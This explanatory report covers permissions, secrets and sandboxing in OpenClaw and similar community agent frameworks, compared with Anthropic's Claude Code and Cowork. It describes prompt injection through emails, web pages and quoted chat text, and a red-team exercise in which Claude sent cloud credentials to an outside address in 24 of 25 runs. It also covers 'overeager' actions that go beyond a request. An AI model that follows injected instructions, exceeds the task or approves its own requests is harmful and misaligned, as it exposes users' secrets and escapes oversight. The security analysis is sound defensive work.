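# Permissions, Secrets and Responsibility in Community-Built AI Agent Frameworks

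## What community agent frameworks are and how they differ from the labs' own agents

A community agent framework is a free, open-source program that connects a commercial AI model to a person's files, accounts and chat apps and lets the model act through them. Its developers work outside the company that trains the model. Whoever installs the program supplies a computer to run it on and an account with a model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its users send it tasks over WhatsApp or Telegram, and it reads their mail, edits their files, runs commands on their computers and replies by text.

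The AI companies also make their own agents, which do much of the same work. Anthropic has Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal or code editor, and Claude Cowork, which handles office work with the files on a user's computer. OpenAI has Codex, which began as a coding agent. With these lab-built agents, one company trains the model, writes the program around it and supports both. A community-built agent may well use the same model, since OpenClaw can run on Claude or on OpenAI's GPT models. When it does, any difference in safety has to come from the surrounding program, how its owner sets it up, and the people responsible for it.

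### How a text model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a mailbox. The program around it (the harness) fills that gap with a list of tools, which are named operations such as "search mail" or "run a command", each with a description of the arguments it needs. The harness sends this list to the model along with the user's request. The model can then reply in ordinary prose, or it can produce a tool call: a short structured piece of text with the name of a tool and the arguments to give it. Producing that text changes nothing in the world. The harness has to read it, carry out the operation, add the result to the conversation and call the model again. In outline:

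```
context = standing instructions + tool list + history + new message
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call: deliver it to the user and stop
    if the harness permits the call: result = run the call
    otherwise: result = "refused"
    context = context + output + result
```

Two of these lines matter most for security. The permission test is ordinary code in the harness, so if that code is sound, the test applies regardless of what text the model produces. The last line is riskier because it adds whatever a tool returns, including text written by strangers, to the same context as the user's instructions, and the model has to tell them apart.

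OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a documentation page from October 2026, describes this cycle with much more bookkeeping. A message starts a run. The harness assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, the installed skills, some files of standing context and any settings for that run. It then calls the model, checks the arguments of each tool call against a formal description of what the tool accepts, executes the call and saves the record. The check can catch a malformed date, but it can't determine whether the user wants an email sent. Runs in the same conversation wait in a queue so that they don't collide. By default, the harness cuts off each attempt at a run after 48 hours, so one text message can set off a very long string of tool calls.

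### The parts of a framework

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into seven components: the user interface, the gateway, the runtime that drives the loop, the model, the skills, the memory, and the "execution nodes" where commands run. The list has no separate component for stored secrets, though it should.

The gateway runs continuously, holding the connections to the chat apps, receiving messages and passing them to the agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* set out a design in May 2026 in which each machine has one gateway that controls every chat channel: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. The desktop app and the command line also connect to it, as do paired phones and computers, which can give the agent access to a camera, a screen recording or a location. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal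 AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists the requirements as an Anthropic API key, a phone with WhatsApp, basic comfort with a terminal and a machine that stays on, which can be an old desktop.

Tools are operations such as reading and writing files, running commands, driving a web browser, and sending messages. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches the agent a particular task. Wang and colleagues describe a typical skill as having a label that helps the agent tell when the skill applies, natural-language instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Much of a skill is therefore prose for the model to follow, and anyone can write one. OpenClaw users share skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

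Memory is what the agent keeps between conversations, such as the user's preferences and facts it has picked up. Transcripts of past conversations are stored separately. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that, since version 2.0, they have been kept in a database instead of loose files.

A secret is a password, API key or access token that lets its holder use an account. An agent needs at least two kinds, one for the model provider and one for each service it uses on the user's behalf. Version 2.0 has a dedicated store for secrets, but the permissions around it matter just as much. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Case Study* (2026) that an OpenClaw agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it. Unless the deployer (the person or organisation that installs and runs the agent) turns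 on sandboxing, the agent can open any file that account can open, including those that hold OpenClaw's own keys and tokens.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a deployer texts an OpenClaw agent over Telegram, "read my email and book the dentist." The dental practice has sent a reminder with some free times. An ordinary run would go like this.

1. The gateway receives the message and checks who sent it. Here the framework accepts an instruction, or declines to. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the October 2026 overview of its defaults, most chat channels answer an unknown sender's direct message with a pairing code and leave the message itself unprocessed.

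2. The harness builds the prompt and sends it to the model provider. This is the first transfer of data. It carries the request, the standing instructions, the descriptions of the skills, and whatever memory and recent conversation the harness includes. No email has left the mailbox yet.

3. The model produces a tool call to search the inbox for the dentist. Here the harness allows an action or blocks it. It might compare the call with a list of permitted tools, or show the deployer a permission prompt (a request to approve the action before it happens), or simply go ahead. For commands on the deployer's own machine, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* gives the last of these as the default, and its maintainers call that a deliberate choice for an agent with a single trusted operator.

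4. The mail tool presents an access token to the mail service. Here the agent uses a secret. The service sees a valid token, and unless the deployer has given the agent an identity of its own, nothing in the token separates the agent's request from its owner's.

5. The search results join the context, and the harness sends the enlarged context to the model provider. This is the second transfer, and it is usually the one that matters. It contains the dentist's reminder along with anything else that matched the search.

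6. The model, now working from the reminder, calls a calendar tool to find a free morning and then another tool to write back to the practice. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for each call. The reply to the practice differs in one respect from everything before it: it reaches someone outside, in the deployer's name, and the deployer may not be able to take it back.

7. The model produces a reply with no tool call in it, something like "Booked for Tuesday at 9:30." The gateway delivers it, the harness saves the transcript, and the agent may add the name of the practice to its memory.

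The harness calls the model four times for a single sentence, once each to produce the mail search, the calendar lookup, the booking and the final reply. A harness normally sends the whole accumulated context with every call, so the dentist's email goes to the provider three times. IMDA points out that these transfers happen automatically, and that users may unknowingly send sensitive files or emails to an outside company. Version 2.0 has an incognito mode, which keeps the conversation out of the usual transcript and memory on disk, but Pogorelec notes that the provider still receives every message. A deployer can avoid the transfers by running an open model on their own hardware, which OpenClaw supports, but IMDA says most agents rely on an external model.

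The deployer also didn't specify a day, a price, or whether the agent could move another appointment to make room. The model guesses these details, and step 3 is the only chance for anyone to object before the harness acts on the guesses.

### The vocabulary of things going wrong

Prompt injection can happen at step 5, when the agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page with hidden text containing an instruction to disclose the rest of its context. In the dentist example, the instructions would be in an email. Its sender needs no access to the deployer's Telegram account and never has to pass the check in step 1, because the agent fetches the email itself.

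A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. A prompt injection might override an instruction to leave the tax folder alone, but a sandbox that excludes the folder keeps the agent out even if the model ignores the instruction. The sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes inside the boundary, so an agent that has to read and send mail can still send the wrong mail.

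A security advisory is a report of a flaw in a particular project. The project's maintainers may publish it, usually with a fix, or close it as invalid, so the number of published advisories depends partly on what they count as a flaw. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that show a successful prompt injection but no bypass of a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Many entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 and above means critical. IMDA reports ratings from 1 to 5, where 4 means "High", so scores should be reported with their scale. A project with many CVEs may have careless code, many people looking for flaws, or both.

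### OpenClaw's first year

Steinberger released the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, and it was called Clawdbot by early January. Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, raised a trademark complaint. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes him as saying it had always mattered to him that OpenClaw stay open source. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the project would "live in a foundation". By the middle of the year the foundation existed as an American non-profit. In its launch announcement, it named ten paid staff, six of them engineers, and said it aimed to be neutral ground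 for every model and lab.

According to the same announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team at OpenAI, which is a major donor, although the University of Michigan gives more. The code carries the permissive MIT licence, so anyone unhappy with the project's direction can copy it and develop it separately. None of this suggests that OpenAI dictates what goes into OpenClaw, but the person with the final say on its design works for one of the model providers it connects to, which is relevant to how neutral the project is and what "community-built" means here.

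OpenClaw's growth is hard to measure. The project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, on 2 March 2026, and Wang and colleagues put the figure above 330,000 in May. Stars are public bookmarks, so they show interest but are weak evidence of use. The foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week but doesn't define a claw. That rate would add up to more than 230 million a year, so the foundation is almost certainly not counting people who install the program and keep it.

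OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. In its release post, the project counts 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all it had ever merged. Before that, it had published 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days. At that pace, a claim about OpenClaw's defaults can go out of date within weeks, so it needs a date and preferably a version number.

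### Other frameworks

OpenCode, from a company named Anomaly, is a coding tool that a developer opens in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop app. Unlike OpenClaw, it doesn't need a chat gateway for that work, since the person giving instructions is normally at the keyboard. The project's home page, OpenCode's *The open source AI coding agent*, lists more than 75 model providers and, in September 2026, gave an audience of 16 million developers a month by the makers' own count. In their October 2026 *OpenCode review*, Brethof AI's testers describe two modes, a "plan" agent that can't edit files and a "build" agent that can.

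Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is much closer to OpenClaw. Its owner runs it on their own machine under the same MIT licence, and it has persistent memory and writes skills for itself as it works. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes a single background process that connects the chat apps, keeps track of conversations and runs scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's gateway is nearly the same. Nous Research also trains models, so Hermes Agent is a third-party harness only when its owner connects it to another company's model. A third project, NanoClaw, runs its agents in containers (isolated compartments within one computer), so they start with less access to the machine than OpenClaw's agents do.

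Large companies have also built on OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs it together with NVIDIA's open models and a runtime intended to be more secure, and Microsoft's Scout agents use OpenClaw code inside a commercial product. Customers who deploy these products get the software through a large company rather than directly from the volunteers.

### Who is involved

Five parties are involved in the dentist booking. The model provider receives the emails and produces the tool calls. The framework maintainers wrote the gateway and chose its default settings. A skill author, quite possibly unknown to the deployer, may have written the instructions for handling mail. The deployer installed all of this, connected the accounts and sent the message. The fifth party is the people whose data the agent holds: the receptionist at the practice and everyone else whose emails turned up in the search. They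 didn't choose the framework, and most will never learn that it read their messages.

With a lab-built agent, the first two parties are the same company. If the deployer had given the same errand to Claude Cowork, Anthropic would have written the harness, set its defaults, run the model and received the emails under its terms with the deployer. With OpenClaw and a Claude model, Anthropic supplies only the model. OpenClaw's maintainers, who have sold the deployer nothing, decide whether step 3 includes a permission prompt.

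OpenAI also publishes the source code of Codex's command-line program, so open code doesn't distinguish community frameworks from the labs' own agents. The two can also work together. OpenClaw can hand its agent loop to Codex, so that OpenAI's harness manages the exchange with the model while OpenClaw keeps the gateway and the chat channels. A single booking then passes through both a community framework and a lab-built agent.

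## Who can give the agent instructions

People can send instructions to an OpenClaw gateway through chat apps or by connecting directly from a browser control page, the command line or a paired phone. The gateway checks chat senders against a list and requires a credential for direct connections. The stricter check on direct connections makes sense because anyone who gets access this way can usually change the agent's settings as well as give it tasks.

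### Sender lists and pairing codes

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages. By default, the agent ignores a new sender until the owner approves their pairing code, as in the dentist example. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The owner can instead admit a fixed list of people, admit everyone, or turn direct messages off. In a group, the gateway first checks whether the group and sender are on its permitted list, then whether the message mentions the agent.

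The gateway relies on Telegram or Slack to report which account sent a message, so anyone who takes over the owner's Telegram account can also instruct the agent. Display names are much weaker evidence of who sent a message because people can choose their own. OpenClaw has settings that let some channels match senders by name, and all of these settings have "dangerously" in their names.

A sender list controls who can start a run, but text from people who aren't on the list can still reach the model. By default, when an approved colleague replies to someone else's message, the model receives the quoted text and the thread history, even if the quoted author isn't on the list. Someone whose own messages the gateway would ignore could therefore attempt prompt injection. The owner can filter this material by sender, but the filter is off by default.

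### Tokens, passwords and devices

By default, direct connections to the gateway require a login, normally a long random token. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the set-up program generates a token even if the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. The gateway will not start with a blank token or one of the placeholders printed in the documentation. Each browser or phone also has its own cryptographic key, which the owner approves once in a step called device pairing. A new device therefore usually needs the owner's approval as well as the token.

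A program that presents the token to the gateway's web interface gets the owner's full powers, even if it requests narrower ones. A deployer who gives the token to a colleague or pastes it into a script is therefore giving that colleague or script the same powers as the owner.

Organisations can put their own login system in front of the gateway. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy* describes a setup in which a reverse proxy (a web server that forwards visitors' requests to a program behind it) signs each person in and passes their identity to the gateway. This works only if no one can reach the gateway without going through the proxy, and if the proxy removes any identity claims that visitors have added themselves.

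Researchers have found flaws in both kinds of check. In versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, someone who already had the shared token could skip device approval and claim administrator rights, according to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*. The fix requires pairing for those connections. Another flaw let a user with permission to write messages change the list of approved senders, which should have needed higher rights. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) rates it 7.1 out of 10, and version 2026.3.24 fixed it. Both flaws required existing access, so they mattered most on gateways that several people used.

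### Why a local connection counted as the owner

Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* explains that early versions of OpenClaw, by default, gave full access without a login to any connection from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. This was partly reasonable, because a program running under the owner's account can generally read OpenClaw's files anyway, including its tokens, so a login would have stopped very little. OpenClaw's maintainers still treat anyone who can modify those files as a trusted operator.

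The assumption that local connections come from the owner failed when owners wanted to reach the agent from elsewhere. They commonly do this by running a reverse proxy on the same machine. The proxy receives a visitor's connection and opens its own connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1. Unless the proxy passes on the visitor's real address and the gateway checks it, a remote stranger's connection looks the same as the owner's. Kaspersky reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into installations in January 2026 and found Anthropic API keys, Telegram tokens and months of chat history. O'Reilly could also send messages as the user and run commands with full administrator privileges.

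The gateway now looks for signs that a proxy has forwarded a request. If it finds them, it doesn't treat the connection as local, and it rejects ordinary logins through a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has configured that proxy. The same mistake in the web server's settings should now produce an error message instead of an open control panel. The gateway still automatically approves a new device that connects directly from the same machine.

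### CVE-2026-25253

CVE-2026-25253 let attackers take over even gateways that accepted only local connections, because it leaked the gateway token through the owner's own browser. One click on a malicious link could make the browser control page send the stored token to an attacker, who could then use it to change the gateway's sandbox and tool settings and run commands on its host. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity 8.8 out of 10, or High.

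The fix makes the user confirm any new gateway address before the page connects to it. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. Techzine reported soon afterwards that most of the OpenClaw installations visible on the internet were running older versions without the fix.

### How many gateways face the internet

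Security firms estimate how many gateways are exposed by connecting to public internet addresses and looking for gateways that respond. Published totals for 2026 range from under a thousand to 245,000, mainly because the counts use different definitions of "exposed".

The smallest count of exposed installations comes from a researcher's search in late January. According to Kaspersky, it found nearly a thousand with no authentication, so a stranger could have accessed any of them. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a much larger number, 21,639 on 31 January, which the firm counted by matching the title of the control page. Most of those pages still required a token, so a visitor couldn't just start giving orders, but being visible exposed them to password guessing and any future flaw in the login. Less than a week earlier, the firm had seen only about 1,000, so some of the gap between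 the two counts also reflects real growth.

The count also depends on the method. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, gives more than 30,000 for the security firm Bitsight, but that includes every gateway it observed between 27 January and 8 February, even those online for only part of the period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another firm, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 instances on only 28,663 internet addresses. By 12 February, SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, calls this a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. People can't have installed the program that fast, so most of the jump probably came from the scan finding instances that were already there.

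The May figure of 245,000 is the least reliable. It adds together two scanners' totals, about 65,000 and 180,000, but both scanners search the same internet and may well have counted many of the same machines. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* instead gives the two numbers as a range. This is the better reading, although a range that wide mostly shows how much the two totals differ.

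A later Censys count found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios article. That summary is weak evidence by itself, but Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026) supports the figure. Hinton dates the Censys data to July 2026 and reports 113,926 servers for the automation program n8n, more than twice the number for second-place OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's total must be below 57,000. Hinton also repeats Censys's warning that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

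Censys's exposure counts went from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March (if that second-hand figure is right) and about 54,000 in July, so exposure roughly tripled and then fell a little. SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 is not directly comparable with these counts because the two firms use different methods. The fall of roughly 53% by 31 March that longform.social reports comes from comparing that peak with Censys's March count.

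The firms also disagree about whose fault this was. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard claims that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default. Censys says it listened only locally. OpenClaw's current documentation also lists local-only as the default, except for container images, which have to accept outside connections to work. Container installations may explain some of the disagreement. On an ordinary installation today, an owner has to change a setting to put the gateway on the internet, and the gateway won't start with that setting unless a login is required.

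### One trusted person per agent

These checks determine who can access the agent, but they do much less to limit what those people can then ask it to do. This is deliberate. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the program is "built for one trusted person per agent", and that anyone else who shares the agent shares its access to tools.

OpenClaw's earlier guidance assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model". Its newer guidance also allows a team whose members trust each other, and lists group chats as a supported use. In both versions, people who don't trust each other need separate gateways and credentials, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating system accounts.

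Suppose Ana connects an agent to her work mailbox, then adds it to her team's Slack channel and permits all five members to use it. Slack correctly reports who wrote each message. The gateway uses that information to decide whether the agent should respond, but by default it gives Ana's teammate Ben the same tools as Ana. If Ben asks for a summary of Ana's emails about salaries, the agent can search her mailbox with her access token, and the mail service will accept the request as Ana's. The model might decline, but the framework has already allowed Ben to instruct the agent. If the model complies, its answer will appear in a channel that three other people read.

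Kaspersky describes a milder real case in which a user asked an agent to list the contents of its home directory and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat, exposing it without anyone having to break in.

Private messages don't solve Ana's problem. By default, all direct messages to an agent join one continuous conversation, which is convenient for an owner who moves between WhatsApp and Telegram. If Ben writes to Ana's agent privately, his messages join hers. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* calls this the most direct risk of a shared deployment, because one user's history, files and API keys become visible to another. Ana can give each sender a separate conversation by changing one setting, and OpenClaw's security audit command recommends this when it detects several people messaging the agent. But separate conversations still use the same mailbox and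 token. It is safer to keep the personal agent out of the channel and give the team a separate agent, with accounts that hold only what all five people may see.

### Shared sessions in version 2.0

Version 2.0 made sharing much easier. Several people can now work with an agent in the same session (one continuing conversation and its record), see who else is present, and assign the session to a colleague as they would a support ticket. A session can be open to everyone, read-only, open to suggestions, or a draft that doesn't appear in other people's sidebars.

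OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* warns that ownership, sidebar visibility and presence indicators are "usability features, not security boundaries", and that anyone allowed to operate an agent can use all its powers. The gateway checks who may open or write to a session, but an agent running outside a sandbox can, by default, read every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. Hiding a draft from a colleague's sidebar therefore doesn't hide it from an agent that takes instructions from that colleague. An administrator can limit which sessions an agent can read and assign roles that limit each person's connection, but the maintainers describe those roles as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between users.

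The record of who took part in a session shows who prompted it, but not always which words were theirs, because the gateway can merge messages that arrive while the agent is working. If five people share an agent and it sends a damaging email, the transcript may not show who asked for it.

Each person can attach their own model account after signing in to both the gateway and the model provider. A session keeps the account it started with, even when colleagues join, so Ben's requests in a session that Ana started can run on Ana's account. Ben can't select Ana's credential for a session of his own, but the credential isn't isolated from administrators or from any code running under the gateway's system account.

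Some of the new controls are enforced. If the session's creator removes Ben, the gateway stops any work he has in progress there. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the problems the security firm Trail of Bits raised in its audit included long-running tasks that continue after a person loses access.

### A personal tool that people use in groups

The design is sound for one person with one machine. The owner can already read every file and send every email that the agent can, so internal permissions would protect the owner only from themselves, and would add code that could have its own flaws. Steinberger says that most of the project's hardening is aimed at "multi-user threats most users never hit", and that some of it took features away from ordinary users. When people need protection from one another, separate system accounts or machines protect them better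 than rules inside a program that can run arbitrary commands. UNU, which is critical of OpenClaw in organisations, agrees that a single-user architecture is correct for a personal assistant.

OpenClaw is meant for one person, but people also share it, and its developers know this. Steinberger wrote in a post that companies run it in production. It connects to Slack and Discord, which exist for groups, and version 2.0 has owner avatars, mentions and invitations. These features encourage sharing even though the documentation warns against it. Steinberger cited the one-person rule in response to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked a set of OpenClaw agents. Maintainers cite the same trust model when they close reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. The rule is a fair description of what the software promises, but it is less helpful to a team that has already put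 the agent in its channel.

"A team whose members trust each other" also describes fewer teams than it seems to. Ana may trust Ben completely not to attack her computer and still have good reason to keep salary emails from him. Most workplaces depend on this kind of partial trust, which OpenClaw can accommodate only if the organisation splits the agent itself. A small company that followed the guidance strictly would need a separate gateway for each group of people with the same access, and someone to maintain them all.

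### How lab-built agents identify their user

Anthropic handles remote access to Claude Code through the user's Anthropic account. Its Remote Control feature lets users follow and steer a session on their own computer from the Claude phone app. The programmer Simon Willison started it with a single command, and the session appeared in the app. He did not have to choose a gateway token or configure a proxy, which rules out the mistakes that left control panels open in January. He still had to approve every new action, even though he had passed an option meant to skip those approvals.

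At first he got an error message saying that Remote Control was not enabled for his account and that he should contact his administrator, although he was the administrator. Logging out and back in solved it. The incident was trivial, but it shows that Anthropic controls the login and can withhold the feature from an account, for a good reason or by mistake, and the owner of the computer can't override that. The phone app is also Anthropic's, whereas the owner of an OpenClaw agent could use any of a dozen chat services.

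OpenClaw's owner holds the gateway token, and no company can revoke it. Kaspersky, in an otherwise scathing article, lists freedom from lock-in to one company's ecosystem as one of the program's attractions. Most owners still need an account with a model provider, and those who instruct the agent through Telegram need a Telegram account. But an owner who loses one of these accounts can switch to another model or chat app and keep the same gateway, files and sender list.

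For a single user who doesn't want to run a server, the account login is the safer choice, because a specialist team maintains it and the user has little to misconfigure. An owner who wants an agent that no single company can switch off has to do that team's work, which means keeping the gateway local, installing updates promptly, and deciding who belongs on the list.

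## Which actions the agent may take: approvals and sandboxes

Once the gateway has accepted a message, the harness has to decide which of the model's tool calls to carry out. It can ask a person to approve each action, or someone can set limits in advance on what the agent can reach and let it work freely within them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the second approach containment.

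Prompts and sandboxes prevent different mistakes. Suppose the agent in the dentist example decides to move a client meeting to make room for the appointment. A permission prompt would let the deployer object. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent needs the calendar for this job and moving a meeting is an ordinary use of it. But a prompt only helps if the deployer reads it, while a sandbox that excludes the tax folder protects it even when the deployer isn't paying attention.

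### Tool policies in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has separate controls for which tools an agent has, which commands need approval, and where the tools run. Owners choose the tools with allow and deny lists, which can apply to the whole installation, one agent or one model provider. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a denial always overrides a permission, and if an allow list has any entries, the harness blocks every tool that isn't on it.

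In a read-only session, the harness omits OpenClaw's own editing tools from the list it sends to the model, so the model can't call them. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes this as rare among assistants that people use through chat apps, though it acknowledges that Claude Code, Codex and Goose also enforce approvals in code. Claude Code can remove tools in much the same way. Anthropic's documentation says the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so prompt instructions change what Claude attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

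OpenClaw's tool policies allow or deny tools by name, regardless of what those tools can do. If an owner denies the file-writing tool but allows the command tool, the agent can still write files through shell commands. The maintainers openly acknowledge this and rely on the sandbox to limit effects. By default, an agent with the message tool can also send messages to other conversations and chat services, so a request that arrives over Telegram can lead to a post in Slack. A separate setting can confine messages to the current service or conversation.

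### Command approvals in OpenClaw

For commands on the owner's own machine, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings:

| Mode | What the harness does with a command |
|---|---|
| deny | Blocks it |
| allowlist | Runs it if it is on the owner's list, otherwise refuses without asking |
| ask | Runs it if it is on the list, otherwise asks a person |
| auto | Runs it if it is on the list, otherwise usually has a model review it |
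| full | Runs it without an ordinary prompt |

In auto mode, the reviewing model can allow a single low- or medium-risk command, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or pass the decision to a person. On the gateway's machine, the decision also goes to a person after three refusals in a row or whenever the review fails.

OpenClaw ties an approval to the command, the folder it runs in and its environment, and where possible to the contents of the script it runs. If the script changes after approval but before it runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. "Always allow" covers only the same command in the same folder. Saved approvals from before version 2026.8.1 weren't tied to a folder, and upgrading disables them. If a command needs approval and nobody is available to respond, OpenClaw refuses it by default. On a Mac, OpenClaw also hides the approval panel from the agent's screenshots and blocks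 the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending, since an agent that can operate the screen might otherwise approve its own request. The maintainers warn that this doesn't cover third-party automation tools.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents. They don't separate one user from another, and an approved command can change any file that its account or sandbox can change. Their protection also depends on which commands the owner puts on the list. For example, a rule that allows every Python command allows any Python code the model writes. OpenClaw has a strict setting, off by default, that sends code written directly into a command for review.

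The wording of an approval prompt also matters. A plug-in that asks permission to send an email can attach a summary of who will receive it, how many recipients there are, and whether they are outside the organisation. Most people can judge such a summary quickly, but not a shell command. If the plug-in doesn't supply a summary, the harness doesn't generate one.

### The optional sandbox

When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, file tools and commands run by default in a container managed by Docker, a widely used program for isolating software. The gateway stays outside the container. With the standard settings, code in the container has no network connection or administrator rights, and it works in a folder separate from the agent's normal workspace. The owner can share more folders with the container, but OpenClaw blocks sharing of locations where passwords and keys are commonly stored.

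The owner can apply the sandbox to every session or only to those outside the main conversation. The second option would suit Ana, who shares her agent with a Slack channel. Her own chats would still run on her machine, while a colleague who asked for the contents of her home folder would get the container's files instead. The sandbox would not protect her mailbox, because the mail tool would still use her access token.

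Sandboxing makes the agent less useful until the owner does extra work. Without a network connection, the agent can't install software. The default container lacks Node, a program many skills need, and doesn't inherit the API keys in the owner's environment. Owners can let chosen senders run commands outside the sandbox, a feature OpenClaw calls "elevated" mode. An administrator can prevent this by requiring a sandbox for everyone with a given role, and the harness then won't run anything if the sandbox fails to start.

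OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", and the developers are still finding gaps. In version 2026.11.3, they closed one by restricting image previews to the permitted folders in sessions that require a sandbox.

### What OpenClaw turns on by default

That version, released on 10 November 2026, is the newest stable one listed in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026). OpenClaw's documentation of 25 November gives "full" as the default for commands on the owner's machine, with ordinary prompts off. The sandbox is also off by default, according to the September text of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. On a fresh installation, the agent can therefore run any command the model issues, with all the permissions of the owner's account, without anyone seeing the command first. The safe fallback for unanswered prompts has no effect until the owner turns prompts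 on.

The project's security overview nevertheless opens by claiming that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults". The examples that follow are about access: a gateway that listens only locally, pairing codes and approved groups. The claim is fair for access, but the defaults for what the agent may do once someone has instructed it are about as permissive as they could be.

The maintainers can defend this because they built OpenClaw for one trusted operator, who often texts it from a phone while the computer sits at home. An agent that waits for a click at that computer is useless while the operator is out. If only the operator can give the agent orders, asking them to confirm each step adds little. But the agent also reads email and web pages, which may be untrustworthy even when the operator is trusted. A prompt injection in one of them can lead to a command that the operator never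 wanted.

An owner who wants more protection can get it from the settings above. To help check them, one built-in command prints the settings in force for a session, and another runs the security audit.

### Claude Code: prompts, then a sandbox, then a reviewer

Anthropic launched Claude Code with nearly the opposite policy. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's engineers thought this would work because most users were developers, who can understand a command and already install strangers' code several times a week.

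Within weeks they saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Users approved roughly 93% of prompts. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. To measure fatigue, one would have to know how many of the approved actions users should have refused. The prompts still placed a burden on users, who answered about fourteen for every one they turned down and probably didn't read the fourteenth as closely as the first.

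Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses isolation features of the operating system. Commands inside it can read files and write within the project folder, but they can't use the network unless the user permits it. Because these limits prevent many kinds of harm, users no longer have to approve each command, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic's documentation lists reducing approval fatigue as a main reason to use the sandbox, and the company has published the sandbox's source code so that others can inspect it. Commands can still read files outside the project, so protecting any secrets in those files depends largely on the network block, and it is safer to keep secrets out of the sandbox altogether.

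The engineers also noticed that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. These users seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for mistakes, which may well be a better use of their attention. But they have to keep watching and be able to recognise trouble, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or as one person runs several agents at once.

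In auto mode, Anthropic's most recent step in this sequence, a model reviews commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. These figures don't show whether the model is a better or worse reviewer than a tired person, because Anthropic measured people by how often they approve requests and the model by how often it catches bad ones. Anthropic's engineers recommend auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox and say it can't replace one.

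Users can still require their approval for every action Claude Code takes, in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. They can also write rules that block particular tools in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic doesn't want to rely on human or automated reviewers alone. A researcher at the company tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the employee had supplied the prompt, it looked to the model and its safeguards like the user's own request. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the transfer.

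### Why Cowork has a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic decided that asking them to approve commands wouldn't work. Its engineers give the example of a short command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. A developer can tell what it does and whether the pattern is too broad, but an accountant would have to guess, so having to click "allow" wouldn't protect anyone. The engineers argue that the boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions.

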